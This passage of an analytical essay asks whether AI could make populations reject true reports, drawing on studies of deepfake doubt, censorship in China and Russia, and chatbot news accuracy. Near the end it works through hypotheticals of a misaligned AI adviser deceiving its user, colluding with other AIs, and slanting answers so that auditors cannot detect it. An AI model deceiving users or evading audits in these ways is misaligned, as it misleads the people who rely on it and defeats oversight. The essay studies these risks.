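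This report was well attested, and some people still rejected it. Supporters of President Trump were sharing the video as proof that Pretti had been violent, and some of their opponents replied that it was obviously AI. One person refused to believe it without sworn testimony from whoever had filmed it and at least one other witness. No official had told these people to doubt the video. They seem to have known that their opponents sometimes share AI fakes, and to have taken who was sharing this video as enough evidence that it was fake.

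Meanwhile, AI-made images of the shooting were circulating as evidence. Someone had used AI to sharpen a blurry still from a bystander's video, and some viewers thought they saw a gun in Pretti's hand. According to the fact-checkers at Lead Stories, an agent had already disarmed him by that moment, and the AI had added the gun. The image also showed one of the agents without a head. It still went viral, which suggests that many people were choosing what to doubt based on which side they were on, rather than becoming more sceptical of everything.

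The essay quotes doubters but doesn't estimate how many there were or how long they held out. Their doubt didn't keep the footage from the public, and news organisations with large audiences confirmed it was real. The doubt may have mattered more within their own circles, where people who took the video seriously risked being accused of spreading propaganda.

### Two claims of fabrication in Sudan

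Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied two cases from Sudan, where war broke out in April 2023 between the army and a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces. The liar's dividend failed in one case, while doubt spread widely in the other.

In the first case, somebody leaked a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men discussing the country's 2018 revolution. On 16 July 2023, Ardol posted that AI had produced it. Mohamed concludes that the recording was genuine. She examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of his claim and 1.9% expressed acceptance.

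Just over a third of the reasons people gave were that AI couldn't have made the recording. They pointed to local slang, inside jokes and a moment when two voices overlapped. Others said that Ardol had a long record of dishonesty, or that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. So calling real evidence fake may not help a liar who already has a bad reputation. However, the most-liked replies probably exaggerate how united the public was, because people who like a mocking reply push it to the top. The technical argument is also weaker now. A listener in 2023 could reasonably think AI couldn't fake a three-way conversation, but Chowdhury points out that tools such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 can now make highly realistic video within minutes.

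Mohamed also examined replies to a recording that really was AI-generated, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to discuss attacks on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post, but AI came up in only about a tenth of the reasons given. The most common objection was to the Israeli presenter who had shared the recording. Some people accepted it as real and defended what the general appeared to say. Many people were right to distrust the post, but their reasons would also have led them to reject a genuine recording from the same source.

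The second case is about Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who leads the Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war, supporters of the army said that he was dead and that any new footage of him was fake. Some prominent politicians agreed. Other versions of the rumour involved a twin or a humanoid robot. In a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, 378 people had seen a later video of Hemedti. Of these, 52.6% believed it was real, and the other 47.4% rejected it or weren't sure.

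If that figure is roughly right for the wider public, doubt was as widespread as an override would require, at least about whether Hemedti was alive. The rumour also lasted. In July 2023, three months into the war, Ardol said in a statement that it was now easy to imitate even the voices of the dead, which Mohamed reads as a reference to Hemedti. But the 47.4% includes people who were merely unsure, and the survey question was about a video, not a report confirmed by several trusted sources. Sudan had few such sources, since most people had little trust in the media.

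AI may have been only an excuse here. Few AI fakes were circulating in Sudan, and people who wanted Hemedti dead could have used the twin as an excuse instead. Mohamed thinks many people believed the rumour because Hemedti's death would have been a punishment, or might have ended the war. She doesn't measure the belief's effects. Hemedti's own troops presumably knew he was alive, so the rumour was more likely to affect civilians deciding whether to flee or whom to support.

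In the Netanyahu, Pretti and Hemedti cases, the people who rejected genuine footage often seem to have disliked its subject or the people sharing it. A deceiver can exploit that dislike, but mostly to win over people on one side of a dispute. To make a whole population reject a report, the deceiver would also have to raise doubts among people who had no reason to want it to be false.

### Doubting more without judging better

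Doubt could reach those people by spreading from individual recordings to news in general. To see whether it does, we have to separate two things that a warning about fakes might change: discernment, which is the ability to tell true items from false ones, and people's general tendency to believe or disbelieve whatever they see.

Suppose a reader judges 100 true stories and 100 false ones. Psychologists can use signal detection theory to describe her answers with two numbers, discernment and bias. Let T be the share of true stories she accepts and F the share of false stories she accepts. The function z(p) converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Her discernment is d′ = z(T) − z(F), which is 0 if she is guessing. Her bias is c = ½[z(T) + z(F)], which is positive if she tends to say "true" and negative if she tends to say "fake".

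| | True stories accepted | False stories accepted | Discernment (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 84 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After a warning that only makes her suspicious | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| After a lesson that teaches her to spot fakes | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

After the warning, she rejects 19 more false stories but also 15 more true ones, and her discernment is the same as before. In real life the result would be worse, since most news is true. If 95 of every 100 stories she sees are true, the warning leads her to reject about one more false story and 14 more true ones.

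Tulin and colleagues looked for this pattern among 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group saw the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made, and said whether each event had really happened.

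People who had watched the video about disinformation called more of the items fake. The odds ratio was 1.16, or about 4 more items in every 100 if people would otherwise call half of them fake. The increase was about the same for genuine items as for false ones. Discernment was 0.14 in this group and 0.12 in the group that saw no video, so both groups were close to guessing. The video about art had a slightly smaller effect, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero or from the effect of the disinformation video.

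The evidence for increased suspicion is weaker than the odds ratio suggests. That ratio comes from an analysis of thousands of separate ratings. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a bias score for each person, the groups differed in the expected direction, but the difference could have been due to chance. The video also gave no advice on how to spot a fake, so the experiment doesn't show that better teaching would fail. After watching it, many participants said they were scared and no longer knew what to believe. News reports that warn about AI without such advice could have the same effect, and people see many of them.

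The experiments on the liar's dividend give less reason to worry about general distrust. In four of their five surveys, Schiff and colleagues found that hearing a politician call a true story false didn't measurably change trust in the media. In the other, where some participants heard an apology instead, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim of misinformation than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the media had been right. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect on media trust either. People who thought the genuine video was manipulated did trust the media slightly less (a correlation of −0.20), but the distrust may well have come first. These experiments tested only a single denial, and nobody has run a comparable one with a denial every week for a year.

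### What worried readers did next

Unlike surveys, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment can show whether people who feel more doubtful stop using reliable news, because the newspaper tracked what about a third of the participants read afterwards. Readers who had tried, and mostly failed, to spot AI-generated pictures trusted the newspaper slightly less but relied on it more. The newspaper recruited participants by emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up to 1% of its website visitors, and the quizzes took only about four minutes.

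Trust fell only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.02 from 2.91, and trust in the tabloid *Bild* fell by 0.05 from 0.82. For trust in news overall, Campante and colleagues reported a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in their 2025 working paper and about half that in a July 2026 presentation. Either way, most readers still thought the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was much more reliable than the alternatives.

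The extra visits didn't last long. Over the first five days, readers who had taken the AI quiz made 0.08 more visits a day than the control group, compared with an average of 4.7 visits. After that, the researchers could no longer distinguish the increase from chance, and by days 16 to 20 the estimate had fallen to 0.03. The difference in subscriptions grew more slowly, from 0.4 percentage points after two months to about 1.1 after five. In February 2026, the researchers looked for longer-run effects in a different sample of 1,683 people and found none on concern about misinformation or on trust.

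About 94% of the participants were subscribers, and the effect depended on how often they usually visited. The heaviest readers, who already visited more than 11 times a day, added about a quarter of a visit. The lightest readers, who visited about once every three days, added almost nothing, although the quiz had made them just as worried about misinformation. So worried people turned to a trusted newspaper mainly if they were already in the habit of reading it. In a population where few people have that habit, worried people might turn to a friend, a chatbot or nobody at all.

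The simple model behind the experiment also shows how a deceiver might get a different result. In that model, AI adds less noise to the reports of outlets that can filter out fakes. Suppose the noise is 2 for a good newspaper and 4 for an ordinary website. AI adds 2 to the website's noise but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper catches three-quarters of the fakes. The newspaper's noise rises to 2.5 and the website's to 6. Both are less reliable than before, but the gap has grown from 2 to 3.5, so readers have more reason to choose the newspaper. In an extended version of the model, outlets decide how much to spend on catching fakes. The better ones spend more and can then charge readers more, which would strengthen them further.

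All this depends on readers believing that the newspaper can catch fakes. The quiz taught them that they couldn't do it themselves, but gave them no reason to doubt that the newspaper's journalists could. If a deceiver persuaded readers that the newspaper was fooled as often as everyone else, they would expect AI to add 2 to its noise as well. The newspaper's advantage would stay at 2, both outlets would seem worse, and some readers might give up on news altogether. A few well-publicised cases of the newspaper printing a fake could do more to bring this about than any number of quizzes. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) reports a later trial by the same team, which taught some of about 150,000 subscribers to recognise deepfake videos, but that too was designed to test what happens when readers learn about fakes from a newspaper they already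 trust.

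## Controlling what people see and ask

The worried readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* could turn to a newspaper they trusted. Someone who ran that newspaper, or the feed or chatbot that had replaced it, could mislead its readers without having to win an argument. Governments have long tried to control the news this way, and their record shows what such control can achieve and what else it needs to work.

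### Students who didn't look

China's government uses a filtering system, the Great Firewall, to block foreign news sites such as the BBC and *The New York Times*. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens when people can get past it. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave some university students in Beijing free software to bypass the block, gave others no software, and followed both groups for 18 months. The study had 1,800 students according to their draft, but about 1,400 according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the published version.

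Free access by itself changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and almost none of the rest spent time on the blocked news sites. The researchers also encouraged some students for four months, first with newsletters about foreign sites and then with news quizzes that paid small prizes. These students' reading on the Chinese-language site of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. (American subscribers average 12.9 minutes on the newspaper's site.) They kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. Chen and Yang conclude that fear of the government probably hadn't kept students away at first, and that the students had underestimated how valuable the sites were.

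Reading accurate reports changed the students' views. According to SCCEI, the newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests such as those in Hong Kong in 2014, and their trust in the Chinese government was 21.3% lower. Censorship had worked mainly by leaving them with no wish to look for such reports, not by making them reject what they read. That falls short of overriding their trust in evidence, but it may be enough for a government that only wants people not to act on a report.

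The news didn't spread far, either. When a student read foreign sites and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. If 100 such students each had three roommates, about 38 of those 300 roommates would learn of the event from them. This kind of control depends on people's habits, which a few months of quizzes were enough to change. Chen and Yang calculated that the censorship could survive if many more students got free access. But if every student had also received the encouragement, enough of them would have started reading for the news to reach the whole student population.

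### The value of one television channel

In Russia in 1999, only one national television channel was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares that year's parliamentary election results in areas with and without the signal. The researchers estimate that the channel reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 and lowered turnout by 3.8. The study was observational, but they argue that whether an area received the signal was close to accidental once they had allowed for measurable differences between areas.

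By comparison, Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact in American general elections shifted the vote by an average of 0.13 points. Party loyalties were much newer in Russia, which probably explains some of the gap. But people also choose to watch a channel night after night, while they look at a leaflet for a minute at most. This supports the view that running a source people already use is more effective than sending them better messages.

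Governments still try to control what news people see. In October 2026, Turkish police raided Halk TV, one of the few Turkish news channels that air criticism of President Erdoğan, and halted its live broadcasts, according to Pew Research Center's *Turkish police raid offices of major TV news channel*. The same newsletter cites a 2024 survey in which four in ten supporters of Erdoğan's government called the Turkish media completely free, compared with 7% of nonsupporters. Supporters may not notice who controls the news because they like what they hear.

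Still, 8.9 points is about one voter in 11, and a vote is easier to change than a belief about whether something happened.

### Russians who didn't believe their relatives

The clearest cases of people rejecting accurate reports come from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The BBC's *Ukraine war* describes Oleksandra, a 25-year-old sheltering from shellfire in her bathroom in Kharkiv, who sent videos of the bombardment to her mother in Moscow. Her mother replied that the Russian army would never target civilians and that Ukrainians were killing their own people. Another Ukrainian told Meduza (2022) about sending a sister security camera footage and photos of shelled playgrounds, but the sister called all of it fake.

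A *New York Times* report reprinted in The Japan Times (2022) describes several more families. Valentyna Kremyr told her brother and sister in Russia that her son had spent days in a bomb shelter near Kyiv. Her sister answered that no one was bombing Kyiv, and her brother dismissed the news site whose photographs she had sent. Misha Katsiurin, a restaurateur, phoned his father in Nizhny Novgorod to say he was trying to evacuate his wife and children. His father replied that Russian soldiers were handing out warm clothes and food.

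These cases count against the idea that one trusted witness can undo a deception. Earlier, a call from a sister upstream was enough to restore a resident's belief that the dam had broken. Suppose Oleksandra's mother thinks there is a 1% chance that Russian troops are shelling homes, or odds of 1 to 99. If she thinks her daughter would be 1,000 times as likely to report shelling if it were happening as if it weren't, the call should make her 91% sure that it is. But if she thinks her daughter would repeat Ukrainian propaganda either way, the report may be only twice as likely if the shelling is real, and she should be only 2% sure. Joanna Szostek, an expert on Russian political communication, told the BBC that Russian media had presented critics as traitors or foreign agents for so long that people didn't believe even their own daughters.

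What the relatives were denying also matters. Oleksandra's parents accepted that there was some military action but disputed who was killing civilians. A woman in a bathroom can hear a shell land but can't see who fired it, so her word is weaker evidence of who fired it than of the explosion. Kremyr's sister went further and denied the bombing itself. Svetlana, a woman in Cherkasy, said her relatives believed the war was happening but thought politicians should sort it out.

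These stories don't show how common the disbelief was. About 11 million people in Russia have Ukrainian relatives, and reporters had no reason to write about those who believed what they heard. Surveys don't settle the question, because people in a dictatorship may be afraid to answer honestly. VOA, the American broadcaster, cites a study by Alexei Navalny's organisation in which the number of Muscovites who blamed Russia rose during the first week of the war. Some of the doubters changed their minds. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Family matters* (2026), a woman called Kristina says her mother apologised a few months later for refusing to listen, though many other families never made up.

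### What the governments had besides persuasion

Russia's government restricted what people could learn about the war in Ukraine rather than depending on persuasive arguments. State television didn't report the missile strikes on Kharkiv's residential districts or the protests inside Russia. The regulator threatened to block any outlet that used the words "war" or "invasion", and the government banned Facebook and Twitter. Accurate reports then had fewer ways to reach people, and anyone who saw one had little to confirm it.

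A new law also allowed prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "fake" information about the armed forces. Such a law discourages people who know a story is false from saying so, and others who doubt it may then think they are alone. It can't make anyone believe the story. The law may also have led some of the relatives in the phone calls to say what was safe to say on a Russian line.

Finally, the government had tightly controlled the media for many years before the invasion, and stories about a Russia that had never done anything wrong went back to the Second World War. Oleksandra's mother had been hearing such stories long before she had to choose between believing her daughter and believing the television.

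One case suggests that time can matter even without the other two advantages. The parents of Anastasiya, a BBC correspondent, lived in a village that Ukraine controlled, where Russian law didn't apply and other news was available. They kept Russian state channels on all day and set their clock to Moscow time. When Anastasiya phoned from Kyiv on the first morning of the invasion, her mother said that Russia would never bomb the city. She laughed when told about civilian casualties and said that Ukraine had done the same in Donbas. So she accepted fairly quickly that civilians had died, but she already had a response.

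An AI company can't jail anyone, so a chatbot or feed could at most replace control of channels and years of familiarity. For a government that already has both and can jail people, AI would be an addition. Unlike state television, a state-approved chatbot could answer a mother who asks why her daughter's video shows a burning apartment block, inventing an explanation for that particular video in seconds.

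### How much news passes through AI

Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in an international survey used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use ranged from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest. Many more people encounter AI while doing something else. Across nine countries, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*), and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

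The trend in the United States is less clear. In 2025, 9% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Press Gazette reported that the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey found no rise in this use in Britain or America. But in November 2026 the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported a newer Pew figure of about one in seven Americans.

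Chatbots hardly matter yet as a main source of news about a major event. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) asked people for their main source on the November elections. The answers show what share of the public someone would have reached by controlling every service of a given type.

| If one actor had controlled | Share of US adults whose main source it was |
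|---|---|
| Every AI chatbot | 1% |
| Every search engine | 14% |
| All social media | 16% |
| All of these together | 31% |
| All television | 29% |

Even this understates the difficulty, because people have more than one source of news. Social media and video networks reached 54% of people with news across 48 markets, and adding chatbots raised the total only to 56%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). If 10% of people use chatbots for news, about eight in ten of those users must also get news from social media or video networks. The heaviest news consumers are also more than twice as likely to use chatbots for news as people who get news once a day. The people a chatbot could most easily mislead today are therefore also the most likely to hear the truth from another source.

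That could change if people stop going anywhere else. Google users who see an AI summary are less likely to click on a link to another site (Lieb 2025, *Google users are less likely to click on links*). In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. That is a little under half of the 9% who used chatbots for news in those countries, though people tend to overstate such habits. But those who did click were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source.

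### How well chatbots report the day's news

An AI intermediary can mislead people without anyone tampering with it, as Grok did when it called a genuine video of Netanyahu a deepfake. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots get the news right. They wrote a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions on 14 days in February 2026, using each day's BBC stories in six languages, and put them to six chatbots with web search switched on. Each question was about a detail such as a figure, a name or a place.

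Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% of the questions correctly, and Grok 4 was less than a point behind. Gemini 3 Pro got about 94% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 90%, GPT-5 85.0%, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Scores fell by 16% to 17% on average when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. The chatbots would probably also do worse with a small local paper, because the BBC's stories are easy to find online. Still, someone who asked one of the better chatbots about a dam failure a few hours after the BBC reported it would probably have got the right answer.

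The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed a fact in some questions, as a user with a poor memory might, and accuracy among models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Changing a small detail in a real story is different from denying that the event took place. But a resident who has already heard the hoax is likely to put it into her question, and if she asks why the water authority staged the flood footage, a weak chatbot might offer reasons.

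Over 70% of the chatbots' errors came from failing to find the right source. When a chatbot found that source, it almost always gave the right answer. So a deceiver may be able to distort a chatbot's answers by changing what its search tool returns, without retraining the model. Misleading every chatbot at once is harder. Suzgun and colleagues found that different models drew on noticeably different sources for the same events, so a planted page that one model relied on might never reach another.

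### When AI rates the news

A chatbot can affect whether people believe a story that it didn't report. About a third of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask chatbots how reliable a source is. That is only about 3% of the public, but this use ranks high in places with little press freedom, such as Turkey and Hong Kong, and in countries where few people trust the news.

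Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, tested how much such ratings matter. They showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines and asked them to rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility. A second saw a label from GroundNews, a service that classifies the political bias of news coverage, a third saw the same labels reversed, and a control group saw neither assessments nor labels. The researchers also varied the number of likes, shares and comments on each headline.

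In the paper, GroundNews labels raised average accuracy ratings the most, with ChatGPT close behind. People rated headlines highest when ChatGPT called them accurate and lowest when it called them inaccurate. Conservatives gave less weight to GroundNews than liberals and moderates did, while ChatGPT moved all three groups by similar amounts. That even influence would be useful to a deceiver who wants to reach both sides of a dispute, since the doubters in the Netanyahu and Pretti cases came mostly from one side.

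However, the researchers reversed GroundNews's labels but not ChatGPT's verdicts. If ChatGPT mostly doubted headlines that already looked doubtful, some of the gap between the headlines it called accurate and those it called inaccurate would have existed without those verdicts. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how many people would reject a true story because an AI had called it false. An AI could also make people doubt a headline from a stranger much more easily than a warning from the water authority that two newspapers have confirmed.

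The likes and shares had no significant effect on how accurate people thought a headline was. This is mildly reassuring, because fake accounts can inflate these numbers cheaply. But fake accounts that pose as neighbours and talk with people for months might be more convincing than like and share counts.

### Good reasons to trust an AI

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots that people use occasionally and only partly trust. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is about a future in which AI advisers are better than any human adviser and nearly everyone depends on them. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

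1. The AI has been right about almost everything its user could check.
2. Ignoring its advice has cost her something, so she has learned to listen.
3. Checking takes time, and rivals who check less get more done.
4. A false claim comes in the same helpful tone as all the true ones.
5. Her colleagues and the reports she reads depend on the same AI, so they seem to confirm the claim.
6. So she believes it, and never has a particular reason to look further.

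In the essay's example, a politician's AI tells her that a longtime adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has published graphs of his bad advice, and she is getting angry emails from voters about the subject he told her to ignore. All of this can be traced to the AI. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

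I find nothing wrong with the reasoning in such a case.

A sceptic could accept this and still doubt that it applies to a whole population, because the politician is one person and few others could check the claim. The essay predicts that an AI could convince people of slightly crazy things, but not of something as absurd as 1 + 1 = 3.

Suppose each user checks one in 100 of their AI's answers against another source. A lie to one user then has a 99% chance of going unchecked. If the AI tells the same lie to 1,000 users, the chance that none of them checks it is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Somebody would therefore check a lie told to a whole country almost at once, while a lie told to one politician can stay hidden for a long time.

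People also have more reason to check when more is at stake. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and checking takes a minute, checking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would waste more than 100 minutes. A recipe usually doesn't need checking, but a resident who asks whether her street is about to flood should look out of the window even if her AI has been right for years.

### Rivals, leaks and audits

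A user who catches the lie still has to convince others. The easiest way is to ask a rival company's AI, which has no obvious reason to protect the first one. *Powerful misaligned AIs* takes this possibility seriously but doubts it will be enough. The AIs might collude, or the second might never see what the first had said. Even if they disagreed openly, the user might dismiss the dispute as an ordinary mistake or stop trusting both AIs, and that loss of trust would suit a deceiver who only needs to create doubt. But when newspapers and officials have confirmed an event, the AI that denies it will seem to be the faulty one.

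Leaks mainly threaten human deceivers. If 20 employees know that their company's chatbot was told to deny a story, and each has a 1% chance of talking in any month, the secret has about a 9% chance of lasting a year. A misaligned AI that distorted its own answers would have no employees who knew the secret. Control can also keep working after people learn of it. The Beijing students had some idea that their news was censored, but Chen and Yang found that they still couldn't fully correct for it.

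An outside auditor could catch a denial with a single question, such as whether the dam has failed, but catching a slant takes far more work. Suppose an honest chatbot would describe a proposed law favourably in 50% of its answers, and a slanted one does so in 55%. An auditor would need about 800 answers to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and would first have to know that the honest figure was 50%. Each user may also get a different answer, so the auditor's sample may not resemble what anyone else sees. *Believe Me* calls this task "frame-checking" and describes it as much harder than fact-checking.

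### Slanting many answers or denying one event

Control of a feed or chatbot is most useful for slanting many small matters and least useful for denying a large one, because more people seek out news about a major event. About half of Americans usually seek out news and half mostly come across it, but 60% looked for the 2026 midterm results and only 29% happened to come across them. Even among adults under 30, 73% of whom usually come across news rather than seek it out, 47% looked for the results. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reported that 36% of Americans say they turn first to a preferred news organisation for breaking news, while 1% say they turn first to a chatbot.

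Personalised answers make a slant hard to detect, but they also make a denial harder to sustain. Russian television could tell everyone the same false story, and viewers who compared notes would find that they agreed. If a chatbot told one neighbour that the dam was intact and another that the water authority was carrying out a planned release, they would discover the contradiction when they talked. To avoid this, the chatbot would have to give everyone the same account, which any journalist could then publish.

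These protections depend on people knowing there is something to look for. Everyone knew the date of the midterms, and people notice a flood, but nobody looks for a failed safety test they haven't heard about. If a newspaper reported one, an AI company that also ran a popular feed could show the story to fewer people. Most of those who didn't see it would be in the same position as the Beijing students, able to reach the report easily but with no desire to.

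Over several years, a slant could also prepare people for a later denial by damaging the reputation of its likely critics, as Russian television did with critics of the Kremlin. Suppose an assistant lowers its user's trust in a newspaper by half a point each week by making true remarks about the paper's old errors and unnamed sources. If 95% of the accumulated loss lasts from one week to the next, the loss levels off at 10 points. If only 80% lasts, it levels off at 2.5. Whether a deceiver would find this worthwhile depends on how long such effects last, and on whether the user still reads the newspaper and can judge it for herself.

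## Whether verification would hold

A reader who no longer trusts a newspaper can still check its report against other sources, such as witnesses and footage, and specialists can examine a recording that somebody has called fake. These checks can prevent an override only if experts can establish what happened, they do so in time, and the public accepts their findings. People who argue about verification often consider only the first condition.

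### What a clip is worth as evidence

Suppose a clip on social media shows a chemical plant exploding. The clip's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable such a clip is if the plant exploded than if it didn't. If the plant exploded, somebody almost certainly filmed it. When convincing fakes were hard to make, the chance of seeing such a clip without an explosion was perhaps 1 in 100, so the ratio was about 100. If anyone can now make a convincing fake in minutes, and that chance has risen to 1 in 3, the ratio is about 3.

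A viewer who put the odds of an explosion at 1 to 20 before seeing the clip should multiply those odds by this ratio. Each independent source multiplies the odds again, so five independent clips with a ratio of 3 each multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. Clips are independent in this sense if one being forged doesn't make the others more likely to be forged. Five copies of one clip are not independent, so together they multiply the odds by only 3.

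| Evidence for the explosion | Combined ratio | Chance that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| One clip, when fakes are hard to make | 100 | 83% |
| One clip, when fakes are cheap | 3 | 13% |
| Five copies of that clip | 3 | 13% |
| Five independent clips, when fakes are cheap | 243 | 92% |
| Five clips that one forger might have made | 9.6 | 33% |

In the last row, the clips look independent but the viewer suspects they aren't. Let q be the chance that, without an explosion, a single forger would have made all of them. Then n clips give a ratio of 1 ÷ [q + (1 − q)/3ⁿ]. The table uses a q of 10%, so the ratio can't rise above 1/q, or 10, however many clips she sees.

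Someone who wants people to reject a true report can exploit this limit by claiming that all five witnesses belong to the same plot. That weakens them together, which is faster than discrediting them one at a time. A sixth clip would do little to counter the claim, but a different kind of source would help more, such as a seismometer 50 km away that recorded the blast. If a video forger couldn't have tampered with it and its reading has a likelihood ratio of 20, the combined ratio rises from 9.6 to about 193, and the viewer should be 91% sure.

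An attacker spreading a false story has to do the opposite and make one source look like many, as a synthetic consensus does. In either case, easily made fakes aren't enough, because the attacker has to undermine the independence of the real sources or make the false ones look independent.

### A shooting, a war and a blackout

How hard that is depends on the event. Suppose a police officer shoots a man in an empty car park and one passer-by films it. One clip is weak evidence when fakes are easy to make, and an attacker could answer it with two or three invented witnesses. An essay from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, makes a similar point about politicians. If a politician says something damaging on a debate stage, a denial is easy to disprove, but if only one person recorded the remark, the politician may be tempted to call the recording fake. The essay appeared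 before the 2024 US election, and its argument is stronger now that fakes are easier to make. But people live near the car park, and the man's family and doctors know that he was shot, so an attacker might confuse the rest of the country and still fail to fool the people nearby.

A war has thousands of independent witnesses, but a reader on another continent hears from them through a few news agencies and platforms. She can't check for herself that the witnesses are independent. So instead of targeting the witnesses, an attacker can tell her that the agencies all serve one government. In 2022, some Russians were similarly suspicious even of their own relatives in Ukraine.

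In a nationwide power cut, people can see for themselves that their power is out, and no campaign could convince them otherwise. But they can't see whether a storm, a worn-out transformer or a cyberattack caused it. Finding that out requires computer logs that perhaps a few dozen engineers can read. So millions of people may experience an event and still depend on very few sources for the most important facts about it, such as its cause.

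### How newsrooms check footage

Reporters who receive a clip usually try to establish where and when it was filmed. They compare buildings, road signs and hills with maps and satellite images, and check whether the shadows and weather fit the claimed time. They search for older copies, because much misleading footage is real footage of another event. Then they look for the person who filmed the clip and for other witnesses. The confirmation of the Alex Pretti video combined several of these methods.

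The methods work on at least some current fakes. Gooch (2026), in *AI fakes on Minneapolis and Venezuela are spreading like wildfire*, describes a video, reposted by Elon Musk, of Venezuelans crying with joy at the capture of President Maduro. The news agency AFP and the BBC's verification unit both found it false. Jeremy Carrasco, a consultant who teaches people to recognise AI media, noticed that a man in the background stops holding his flag after a woman's head passes in front of it.

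Carrasco was less certain about a video, viewed millions of times, that showed a Somali woman caught at Minneapolis airport with $800,000 in a suitcase. He was 95% sure that OpenAI's Sora 2 had made it, mainly because the suitcase was an odd shape. A reporter could check the story more reliably by asking the airport whether anyone had seized the money, since the answer doesn't depend on how realistic the video looks.

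Experts can also mistake real footage for fake. Carrasco points out that when people repost a video, software may sharpen it to a higher resolution and make it look like AI footage. Reporters therefore try to find the original file. They may fail if the person who filmed the video is dead, in hiding or in a country that admits no foreign journalists.

### What people can see for themselves

Most people who come across a disputed picture don't try to verify it. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviews research in which people often did no better than chance at telling the newest AI images from photographs. Only 2% of participants in one experiment inspected pictures systematically without prompting, for example by zooming in.

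Training can help people spot fake images. Geissler and colleagues gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons or no lesson, then asked them to judge 15 images each. The lessons were written tips, tips with pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work. They raised accuracy on fake images by up to 13 percentage points without making people distrust real ones. This training therefore improved discernment, unlike the video that Tulin and colleagues tested, which gave no advice on spotting fakes.

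But teaching people to spot visible flaws stops helping once generators no longer make them. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates news sites, told Gooch that the visual clues people once used are no longer reliable.

The evidence on video comes from older deepfakes, so it doesn't show how well people would judge a good fake from 2026. A 2022 study cited by the Brennan Center found that 15,000 ordinary people were about as accurate as the leading detection software, although on some pairs of videos fewer than 65% could say which was fake. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with Americans in 2023, using a short educational video about viruses. Viewers found the video less credible when a deepfake of that period replaced the presenter's face or voice.

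Another result from Wegmann and colleagues matters more to whether AI could override trust in evidence. When they laid a faint, drifting copy of the picture over the genuine video, viewers found it less credible too, although the footage was real. Visual flaws probably also make a real clip less credible when a witness films it at night on a cheap phone, while the best fakes no longer need to have such flaws. If so, judging videos by how they look could soon favour the fakes.

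### Automated detectors

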